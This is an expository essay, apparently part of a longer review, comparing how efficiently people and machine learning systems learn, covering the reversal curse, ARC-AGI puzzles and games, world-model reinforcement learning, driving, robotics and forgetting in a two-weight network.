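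Another approach is to have a model write extra training text. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Zitong Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, the developer finds pairs of related documents in the training data and trains a model to write the second document of a pair from the first. That model then writes many new documents, and the developer trains a new model on these and the originals. Unlike the rewriting in Qwenfant, this adds no outside knowledge, because the model that writes the new text was trained only on the same data. In training runs of up to 1 trillion tokens, including repeats and synthetic text, the method achieved up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have brought. If every doubling of the data helps equally, about six times as much real text would bring the same improvement.

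Among models trained on about as much language as a child receives, the largest gain in data efficiency comes from NanoGPT Slowrun, an open contest that fixes the training data at 100 million tokens and sets no limit on computation. In March 2026 its organiser, the research company Q Labs, reported that a group of models with 18 billion weights in total had matched an ordinary model trained on ten times as much data, or 1 billion tokens.

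If the tenfold and sixfold savings multiplied, they would reduce the ratio of 200,000 to about 3,000. They probably don't multiply, since both work by getting more out of the same documents. The tenfold saving grew from about fivefold within half a year, which suggests that the standard recipe was wasteful and that more improvement is likely. But nothing so far comes close to a thousandfold saving.

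That raw ratio is the wrong target for most skills, because much of a leading model's text covers things that no one person knows. For common grammar, the gap is already small. If in-context learning develops when induction heads form, at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, a model would have to learn it from about 20 to 40 times less text to match a child. That reduction is only two to four times the current record, but the record is for average loss, and a method that lowers the loss may not make a particular ability appear any sooner.

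## People and models learning the same facts and concepts

Children and BabyLM models learn from different material, but researchers can teach adults and pretrained models the same new facts. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, Han and McClelland (2025) taught both made-up claims about how well five famous Americans played chess.

Each learner had to work out a hidden ranking, such as Lincoln, Einstein, Kennedy, Presley and Roosevelt from best to worst. In training, the learner saw only sentences about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein", judged each one true or false, and was then told the right answer. The two names in a pair always appeared in the same order. The test covered every pair in both orders. Some questions reversed a taught sentence ("Einstein is worse than Lincoln"), and others required the learner to combine facts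 ("Lincoln is better than Kennedy").

The researchers recruited 72 people, who went through the eight taught sentences 20 times with arithmetic questions in between. They kept the 54 who scored at least 80% in the last four rounds. They also fine-tuned three open language models from 2024, each with about 70 billion weights, on the same sentences. People took about 10 rounds to get 90% of the sentences right, and the models took 35.

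After training, the models answered every taught sentence correctly, but they did worse than people on the test. People scored 90% when the ranking put Einstein above Presley, as most would expect, and 86% when it put Presley higher. The models scored 79% and 73%. Only 8 of the 40 test questions were taught sentences, so a learner that remembered those and guessed the rest would average 60%. The models scored at chance on reversed sentences. They did better at comparing the top and bottom of the ranking, perhaps because the taught sentences always place the top name higher and the bottom name lower.

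Han and McClelland think people do better because they reorganise the material while they learn. In a survey afterwards, 37 of the 54 participants said they had kept an ordered list of the five names in mind during the test, though nobody had told them to. They scored about 10 points higher than the others and answered faster. Llama 3.1, one of the three models, answered almost perfectly when the researchers put the ordered list in its input.

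The evidence for this explanation is a correlation based on people's own reports, and people who had learned the facts well may have found it easier to recall a list. The researchers also fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains only a small set of extra weights, and the models had practised one-word replies, while people could think before each answer. To address part of this, the researchers put all the taught sentences in the models' input and let them reason before answering. The models then learned the sentences within two rounds, faster than people, but still did worse than people on the test. Newer models might not do worse, because they train for longer on step-by-step reasoning.

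### Where people and transformers respond alike

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, found a closer resemblance. Across several experiments, 530 people saw a picture in the middle of a ring of seven other pictures and seven digits. The ring contained a copy of the middle picture, and the correct digit was always three steps clockwise from that copy. Nobody told participants this rule, but they could discover it or memorise which digit went with each picture.

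The researchers varied how often each picture appeared by making the frequency of the $k$-th most common picture proportional to $1/k^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0$, all pictures were equally common, and with $\alpha = 4$, a single picture accounted for 92% of trials. Afterwards they tested knowledge of the rule with new pictures, and memory with old pictures in a ring that gave no help. They also trained small transformers on an equivalent task.

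| Training | Learner | Score on the rule | Score on memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures equally common | People | 86% | 7% |
| All pictures equally common | Transformers | about 100% | chance |
| One picture dominant | People | 17% | 97% |
| One picture dominant | Transformers | about 10% | near 100% |

People and transformers both switched from using the rule to relying on memory at about $\alpha = 1$. When the trials were split evenly between the two kinds of training, 34% of the people and 62% of the transformers learned both strategies.

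Some of this similarity comes from the task, since memorising helps only when pictures recur. But two older kinds of network, given the same task, never learned the rule. In another experiment, participants had to uncover the blurred ring with a mouse, and those who knew the rule found the matching picture first, then moved to its digit. The transformer did something similar with an induction head, although it linked all the pictures to their digits at once.

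The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People who saw varied pictures first and repeated ones later learned the rule better than people who had the opposite order, and they remembered the repeated pictures just as well. Transformers lost whichever strategy they had learned first. These networks had only two layers and started from random weights, while the participants were adults with a lifetime of experience. The study therefore shows that the data lead people and transformers towards the same strategies, but not that both use the same learning rule.

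### The same fact in the input and in the weights

The failure on reversed sentences in Han and McClelland's study was already well known. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name 0.1% of the time. Larger models did no better, nor did models also trained on other facts in both orders.

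Training a model on a sentence that gives a name and then a description raises the probability of the description given the name. Answering the reversed question requires a high probability of the name given the description, which the loss does not measure. Berglund and colleagues note that people also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards, but they know of no human failure as complete as the models' failure on reversed questions.

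Models reverse the same facts easily when the facts are in the input. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested whether Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash could match a description to one of four names. With the whole training set in its input, the model was nearly perfect. After fine-tuning on the same set, it scored close to zero, well below the 25% it would get by guessing. It had learned to choose names that had appeared as answers in training, and the correct name was never one of those answers.

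Fine-tuning did better when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues replaced the words in a system of 110 categories with invented ones, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". Fine-tuned models reversed relations correctly more often than chance, probably because other facts supported the answer. Models given the documents in their input still did better.

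*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) compares a model's weights to the neocortex and its input to the hippocampus, the brain's two memory systems. *Latent learning* (2025) cites experiments from the 1920s in which rats exploring a maze seemed to learn things they had no use for until later. It suggests that memories of particular events let an animal reuse past experience for a new purpose, while learning in the cortex stays closer to the original task. A person asked a reversed question may be able to remember the original sentence and reason from it. A model can't reread the sentence if it has the fact only in its weights, but it can if the sentence is in notes it can search.

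### Ways to reduce the reversal curse

Lampinen and colleagues largely closed the gap by having a model read the facts in its input and write out what followed from them, then adding these statements to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well on reversals as the model with the facts in its input. The researchers call this learning by thinking, and it resembles the list-making in Han and McClelland's study. However, the model that wrote the statements had to be prompted to do so, and its instructions included examples of reversed sentences.

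Changing the training objective also helps. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in missing passages, scored about 80% on one reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved the models' performance on reversals.

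Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined what changes inside networks when they are trained to restore hidden words. On three sets of facts, this training raised accuracy on reversed questions from about zero to between 17% and 100%. Accuracy fell back to 0% if the training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for. The networks' activity for a fact also stayed far from their activity for its reverse, and a simple classifier could not reliably tell such pairs from other pairs of facts. This suggests that the networks stored the reverse as a separate fact. But the classifier could detect only simple linear relationships, so a more complicated link might exist.

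Another repair needs no reversed facts. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". A model with 1 billion weights then got 50% of reversals right, up from almost none. The researchers proved that gradient descent on a one-layer network converges to weights that fit both kinds of statement and favour the correct reversed answer. The proof assumes that the network already represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites. The researchers also suggest adding "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which nearly states the reversed fact.

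A model also shouldn't reverse every statement it learns. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". Every oak is a tree, for example, but not every tree is an oak.

Changes to the data or objective reduce the reversal curse while backpropagation stays the same, so it is not a permanent limit of neural networks. In practice it mostly affects rare facts, because common ones appear in both orders somewhere in the training text. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. The facts most useful to a new employee are often this rare, appearing once in one document.

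### New letters and new words from a few examples

People can also learn a concept from one example, and for years this looked like a clear weakness of neural networks. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum compared people and machines on this ability using Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The learner saw one unfamiliar character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters. People made errors 4.5% of the time, compared with 13.5% for a standard convolutional network.

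The researchers' own program, Bayesian program learning, made errors only 3.3% of the time. It treated each character as the result of a short drawing procedure made up of pen strokes, and looked for the procedure most likely to have produced the image:

$$P(\text{procedure} \mid \text{image}) \propto P(\text{image} \mid \text{procedure}) \times P(\text{procedure})$$

The last factor is the program's prior. It had learned from 30 other alphabets which strokes and joins are common, so it could learn a new letter from a single example.

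In 2017 Pranav Shyam and colleagues reduced the error to 1.5% with a network that had no built-in concept of a stroke, though they trained it on more data. So a machine didn't need the human-like structure to recognise characters. Lake and colleagues replied in 2019 that most networks had learned only that one task, while people and Lake's program could also split a character into strokes, draw new versions of it and invent similar characters.

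A second weakness was in combining known parts. In 2018 Lake and Marco Baroni found that a network that had learned "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" usually failed at "jump twice". Five years later, they taught people a small invented language from 14 examples. For example, if "dax" means a red circle, "lug" means a blue one and "dax fep" means three red circles, then "lug fep" should mean three blue ones. People gave the systematic answer 81% of the time, and an ordinary transformer gave it 82% of the time.

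The transformer had first practised on many thousands of small languages. Word meanings changed from one language to the next, so the network couldn't rely on memorising them and had to work out each language from the examples in its input. Its weights stayed fixed during the test. Varied data also led both people and transformers to the rule in the picture task. The language network still failed at kinds of generalisation that its practice hadn't included, such as handling much longer sequences. The result shows that a standard network can learn to combine words systematically, but only with the right kind of practice. People come to the experiment with years of practice in a natural language.

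### ARC puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests, which Chollet began in 2019, present a new rule in every puzzle. The learner sees a few small grids of coloured squares, each beside a transformed version, and must produce the exact output for a new grid. Here is a simple puzzle in the same style, with R for red, B for blue and a dot for an empty square:

$$\begin{bmatrix} R & \cdot & \cdot \\ \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\ \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \end{bmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{bmatrix} R & R & R \\ \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\ \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \end{bmatrix}$$

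$$\begin{bmatrix} \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\ \cdot & B & \cdot \\ \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \end{bmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{bmatrix} \cdot & B & \cdot \\ \cdot & B & \cdot \\ \cdot & B & \cdot \end{bmatrix}$$

$$\begin{bmatrix} \cdot & \cdot & B \\ R & \cdot & \cdot \\ \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \end{bmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{bmatrix} \cdot & \cdot & B \\ R & R & R \\ \cdot & \cdot & B \end{bmatrix}$$

A red cell fills its row, a blue cell fills its column, and red covers blue where they cross. If the new grid has a blue cell at the top of the middle column and a red cell in the bottom right corner, the answer is a red bottom row with the rest of the middle column blue.

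ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format but uses longer chains of rules and rules that depend on context. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the still grids with interactive games. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) gives human performance as 100% on all three versions, but that figure describes groups, and individuals score much lower. In tests with over 400 people, the average person solved 60% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles they tried. For ARC-AGI-1, the paper puts the average online worker's score at 77% on the public evaluation puzzles, but the original study, by Solim LeGris and colleagues in 2024, reported 64% for the evaluation set and 76% for an easier training set.

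Leading models solved only a few per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles when the test came out. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on it and over 96% on ARC-AGI-1. Vahdati and colleagues find that scores drop by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 whatever the method, and they see this as a sign of a fundamental limit in combining rules. However, the best system in their survey drops by only about an eighth, and it scores higher than the average person on both tests.

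### Why ARC scores rose

Some of the progress came from search. Suppose a program has 100 simple operations, such as "fill the row of every red square". My example above needs two of them in the right order, so the program would check at most 10,000 combinations against the three worked grids. A five-step puzzle would have 10 billion combinations. Language models narrow the search by proposing a rule, checking it and revising it, but at first they still used a lot of computation. OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 a puzzle on ARC-AGI-1. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at about $12 a puzzle. The cost fell largely because GPT-5.2 Pro made fewer parallel attempts.

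Practice on similar puzzles also helped. OpenAI trained the version of o3 that ARC Prize tested on 75% of the public training puzzles. In 2025 ARC Prize noticed that a Gemini 3 model, given grids of plain digits, used the correct ARC colour for each digit in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention colours. The winner of that year's contest, which limits computing power, needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. People in the human studies had far less practice.

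But practice can't explain every result. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights, solved 20–34% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles it tried, each time after training only on the puzzle it was solving. Several stronger systems also adjust their weights for each puzzle, by hiding one of its solved grids and learning to predict it from the others. These systems keep learning during use, though they usually discard the changes before the next puzzle.

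Solving the puzzles also takes prior knowledge of objects, counting and geometry, and people see each grid as a picture. A language model usually receives the grid as text, row by row. In a grid 30 squares wide, two squares that touch vertically are 30 places apart in the text. In 2025 Keya Hu and colleagues treated the puzzles as images and trained a small vision network from scratch, without any language. A group of such networks scored 60% on ARC-AGI-1, close to the average person. Some of the early gap between people and models therefore came from perception rather than the ability to learn a rule.

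Nobody has measured how much each factor contributed to the overall rise. None of these factors required replacing gradient descent, which weakens the claim that the learning rule kept machines from solving such puzzles. The rise is weaker evidence of sample efficiency, because comparing only a few worked grids leaves out all the earlier practice.

### Whether equal scores mean equal learning

If a machine matches people on new material, the ability doesn't depend on learning in exactly the human way, but the result doesn't show how the machine learned. For example, a rule about red and blue squares and a rule about the digits that stand for them may both fit every worked grid in a puzzle, yet give different answers on another grid.

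Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues (2025) asked people and models to solve puzzles and state the rule behind each one. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles built around single ideas such as "inside" or "on top of". When the grids were given as text, the best models matched human accuracy, but their rules relied on superficial features more often than people's did. When the grids were given as images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, although they often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the ideas with text and understated it with images.

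## People and machines learning the same games and physical skills

In the experiments with facts and puzzles, researchers chose what each learner saw, but a player in an unfamiliar game has to gather information by acting. Machines long looked far worse at this than people. Early Atari programs needed tens or hundreds of hours of play to reach a level that people reach in minutes. This may be because people have a better way of learning, or because they already know a lot about games and the world.

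In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested the second explanation with a platform game. The player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, and carries a key to a door. The researchers redrew the game in several ways but kept the layout and the shortest route the same. They recruited 120 people online for each version and didn't tell them the goal.

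| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Objects with misleading looks, such as spikes drawn as ice cream | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| No two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
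| All visual cues about objects removed | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the last version, people moved almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay, and many who finished said they could do it only by memorising the game.

To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder for any learner to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning program, with an added reward for curiosity, on a smaller game. The program needed about 4 million inputs, and hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces could hold the player made no significant difference. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked similar, and then by a factor of about two. It used a convolutional network, which has a built-in prior that things that look alike are alike.

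People's prior knowledge can also hurt their performance. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game before they found the rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

But the experiment doesn't explain the whole gap. In the smaller game, people made about 3,000 inputs a minute, or roughly 60,000 in 20 minutes. The program needed more than 60 times as many, on an easier game. The players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a figure left. Changing either in the original game raised the average time to about 3 minutes. Dubey and colleagues didn't test people without any of this knowledge, though they noted that they themselves struggled with a version that removed nearly all of it.

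### A program that starts with human-like assumptions

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) gave a program called EMPA some of the assumptions that people bring to a game. EMPA assumes that the world consists of objects, that objects of the same type behave alike, and that events such as pushing, destroying or picking up happen when two objects touch. It also assumes that a game ends when no objects of some type are left.

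These assumptions still allow more than $10^{37}$ possible games with ten types of object. EMPA keeps the rules that best explain what it has seen. It brings together types of object that it hasn't yet seen touch, because such contacts reveal the most about the rules. It then simulates possible moves under its best guess at the rules and looks for a plan that wins.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple video games, with 20 people playing each game. Every object was a plain coloured block, so neither people nor programs could recognise a key or a monster. The measure of efficiency was

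$$\kappa = \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

A player who finishes all five levels in 1,000 steps gets an efficiency score of 0.005, and one who finishes two levels in 1,000 steps gets 0.0008. EMPA came within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games and did better than people on about two-thirds of them. A standard deep reinforcement-learning program was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game about pushing boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. The deep-learning program took 250,000 steps to win two levels and never won the rest.

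People slow down when their assumptions stop helping, and a program learns much faster when it starts with similar ones. Together, the two experiments make it likely that prior assumptions account for much of the human advantage in simple games. But knowledge of objects helps a learner most if the learner also uses it to decide what to try next. Even with its assumptions about objects, EMPA failed at many more games when Tsividis and colleagues replaced its way of exploring with random moves or removed parts of its planner.

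EMPA also had advantages that people lack. It received a list of the objects and their positions, so it never had to interpret an image. It described rules in part of the same language that the games' designers had used to write them, so the correct rules were usually among its candidates. Because EMPA isn't a neural network, its success doesn't show that gradient descent would learn as quickly from the right starting point. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether a machine could acquire such priors from experience or would need engineers to build them in.

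### Practising inside a world model

EMPA simulates moves before making them. Neural networks can do something similar through model-based reinforcement learning, in which the program alternates between learning a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and practising inside it.

1. Play the real game for a while and record what happens.
2. Train the world model to predict the next situation and the reward from the current situation and action.
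3. Start from a recorded situation, try different actions inside the model, and let it predict several steps ahead.
4. Train the policy, which chooses actions, to prefer the ones that turned out best, and train a value function $V$ to estimate future reward.
5. Return to the real game with the improved policy, and use the new records to correct the model.

To score an imagined plan, the program adds up the predicted rewards for $H$ steps and then the estimated value of the situation at the end:

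$$\hat{V} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, \hat{r}_t + \gamma^H\, V(\hat{s}_H)$$

The hats mark predictions, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the program looks two steps ahead. Going left brings a reward of 1, then 0, and ends in a situation worth 2, for a total of 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. Going right brings no reward at either step but ends in a situation worth 4, for a total of 0.81 × 4 = 3.24. Training then makes the policy more likely to go right, although the program hasn't made any real moves.

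A world model's mistakes add up over a long imagined sequence. To handle this, *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses actual rewards early in training and for recent experience, and imagined rewards for older records. The imagined rewards also let the program learn new things from an old game by replaying it with its current, better policy.

EfficientZero V2 was tested on 26 Atari games and allowed 100,000 decisions in each, about two hours of play. When DeepMind set a human baseline for Atari games in 2015, its tester also practised each game for about two hours. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human score is 1, EfficientZero V2 had a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29.

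The mean of 2.43 is misleading because two games, Breakout and Demon Attack, contribute 1.0 of it. The program beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games and did very badly on a few others.

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 |
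| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 |

Most of the successes were in games that reward good moves often. Rewards are rarer in Freeway, where a chicken scores only after crossing a busy road, and in Private Eye, where a detective has to search many screens for clues. A world model doesn't help if its training data includes no rewards, whereas a person who sees a chicken beside a road can guess the goal at once. Agent57 beat such games with an added reward for curiosity, but it needed far more play.

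Minecraft, which places the player in a large three-dimensional world, is a harder test. To get a diamond, a player must collect wood, make a series of tools and dig deep underground. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first program to find diamonds without human examples or a special curriculum. Every copy the researchers trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, about 58 days of play at normal speed.

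*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how its successor, Dreamer 4, built a world model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then practised entirely inside that model, without playing the game itself. Dreamer 4 was the first program to get diamonds this way, and it did better than an earlier OpenAI program that had used 100 times as much data. It also beat versions that only copied the recorded players, so it learned something from practising in the model that it had not learned from imitation. But it found a diamond in fewer than 1% of its games, and 2,500 hours is far more than a person needs.

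### Whether imagined practice counts

Byrnes objects that imagined practice should count as practice. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing some 40 million games against itself. If AlphaZero needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could simulate the rest internally, Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how it learns. He adds that a person playing chess in her head gives little attention to anything else, so her imagined games take up time she could have spent on new experiences.

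Machines can do a lot of imagined practice. In simulated control tasks, EfficientZero V2 evaluates 32 imagined states for each choice, and a rival method with similar scores evaluates 9,216. People also rehearse mentally, perhaps partly through replay in the hippocampus, but nobody has measured how much a person rehearses while learning a game, and there is no evidence that it approaches millions of games.

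If a company wants to teach a robot that breaks when it falls, real experience is scarce, so a program that needs two hours of it is useful however long it practises internally. That internal practice is a much stronger objection to the claim that machines now learn as people do. EfficientZero V2 shows that gradient descent can learn many simple games from as little real experience as a person needs, but it may do so by practising far more between those experiences.

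### Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's successor to its static grid puzzles, tests whether a system that already knows a lot can learn a new game during its first attempt, whereas an Atari program learns one game from scratch. The games take place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a square, but nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 such games, 25 of them public.

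The score depends on the number of actions. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and a system needs $a$ actions, it scores

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a small, capped bonus for using fewer actions than the baseline. A system that takes 20 actions where people take 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game of five levels, a system that matches people on the first four and fails the last scores 67%. Thinking is free, since only actions that affect the game count.

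To set a human baseline, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a typical attempt lasted about seven minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished it, so the human score of 100% again means that some people in each group finished the game, not that everyone did. The baseline for each level is roughly the median among the people who completed it. At launch, ARC Prize had used a harder standard, the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

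In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, all on ARC Prize's standard harness. Developers could by then train on similar games, which may explain part of the rise. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It stated the rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre.

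Part of the early difficulty may have come from reading the screen. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize disagrees, because a custom harness from Duke University researchers raised Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1% without changing the screen's format. But the harness let the model write code to search and transform earlier screens, which could also have made them easier to read. On another game, the model scored 0% with and without the harness.

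### Why another harness gave 99.9%

The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, but with OpenAI's models it discards the rest of the model's reasoning after every action. The provider adapter, another harness, keeps the reasoning and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter, higher than with the standard harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the adapter run cost $19,000 and the standard run cost $26,000.

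Memory made more difference than extra thinking. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter even with reasoning set to "none", 34 points above its score on the standard harness with reasoning set to maximum.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, when it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could reach 38.3% with the same two features. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's reply that ARC Prize rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. The 99.9% is legitimate under that rule. The adapter makes the comparison with people fairer, because people keep their train of thought from one move to the next, though the standard harness gives a cleaner comparison between companies' models.

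On the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that it wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it invented while playing. These notes are a world model in text rather than in weights, and they resemble the rule descriptions that engineers built into EMPA. *Schema* (2026) presents another such agent, which learns unfamiliar games by writing programs. Astra's weights stay fixed while it plays, so a system can learn a short, unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person, measured in actions, without changing its weights, as long as it can keep its notes and reasoning.

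Later results support the same conclusion. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter, and that the research group Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Tufa Labs' system had to run offline on a single graphics chip within nine hours. A year earlier, the group had won the preview competition with 12.58%, using a small network that learned which actions would change the screen. Competition systems are purpose-built, so their scores are weaker evidence of general ability, but they show that a system can do well on these games without a giant model.

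### Learning to drive

Games have clear rules, and losing does no harm. The gap between people and machines in the amount of practice looks much larger in driving. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Waymo's cars have driven roughly 200 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software.

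A teenager also has 16 years of experience with moving objects, streets and other people's behaviour. Even counting those years, Patel finds that the companies needed a thousand to ten thousand times as much data. A rough calculation for Tesla falls within that range. Driving 10 billion miles at 30 miles an hour takes about 330 million hours, which is about 4,000 times the roughly 80,000 waking hours in 16 years. The ratio for Waymo's driverless miles is only about 80, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Both ratios are based on miles driven rather than miles used in training, and a network learns very little from a long stretch of empty motorway.

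Driverless cars also have to meet a higher standard than new drivers. About one person dies for every 80 million miles driven on American roads, and teenagers have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as adults. A company can't run a driverless fleet that is only as safe as a teenager, and it has to find failures too rare for any one driver to meet in a lifetime. To compare learning speeds, researchers would need to know how many miles a system took to drive as well as someone who has just passed the test, and they can't work that out from a fleet's total mileage.

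The size of the car's computer might also partly explain why self-driving systems need more driving data than people do. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion weights of 4 bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. Under the Chinchilla law, a model that is far too small for its data needs much more data to perform as well as a larger one. But the law describes language models, and "too small" there means relative to the training data, not to a brain.

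Byrnes grants that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with a fleet's mileage is unfair, because the teenager also has a lifetime of other experience. As a fairer test, he proposes giving any general learning algorithm that researchers already know the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books, and then 30 hours of driving. He says that no existing algorithm would become a human-level driver this way, and that companies would have used one if it existed, because it would have been far easier than what they did. This is a good argument that today's methods lack something, but weaker evidence of how much they lack. A company might avoid such a system because it wouldn't fit in a car or would cost too much to train, though Byrnes rejects both explanations.

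### Learning to control a robot

Patel's comparison for robots is harder to dismiss. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while networks trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended tasks. Since the person and the network use the same arm, its motors can't explain the difference. But the person has used her hands all her life and mainly has to learn how her movements map onto the robot's. The players in Dubey's experiment coped with a simpler change in mapping when the arrow keys were reversed. The network has to learn both the mapping and how cups, drawers and cloth behave when pushed.

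Machines can learn some physical skills quickly. In 2022 Philipp Wu and colleagues used an earlier version of Dreamer to train a four-legged robot, without a simulator, to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour. Children take months to learn to walk, though their bodies are harder to balance and keep growing. Machines have needed much more practice to learn skills with the hands. Wang and colleagues cite a controller that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects of different shapes. A walking robot can measure its own speed and get a reward at every step, but a robot tidying a kitchen gets no such reward unless someone works out how to measure tidiness.

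## Experiments on networks trained on one task after another

A robot that can walk should still be able to walk after it learns to open a door. Standard networks often lose the old skill, because training on a new task can erase what they learned from an earlier one. This is one reason developers freeze a model's weights when they release it, so it matters for the claim that machines stop learning while people continue. Whether frozen weights are a limit of the technology or partly a choice depends on whether this forgetting can be prevented.

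### Forgetting in a network with two weights

A very small network shows how forgetting happens. It multiplies its two inputs by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and adds the results. Both weights start at zero. In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 1. The two weights have the same gradient, so they rise together until they reach (0.5, 0.5), which solves the task.

In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 0. The network at first answers 0.5. The second input is zero, so $w_2$ doesn't affect the answer and doesn't change. Training lowers $w_1$ to zero, which leaves the weights at (0, 0.5). On task A, the network now answers 0.5 instead of 1, so half of its original error has returned.

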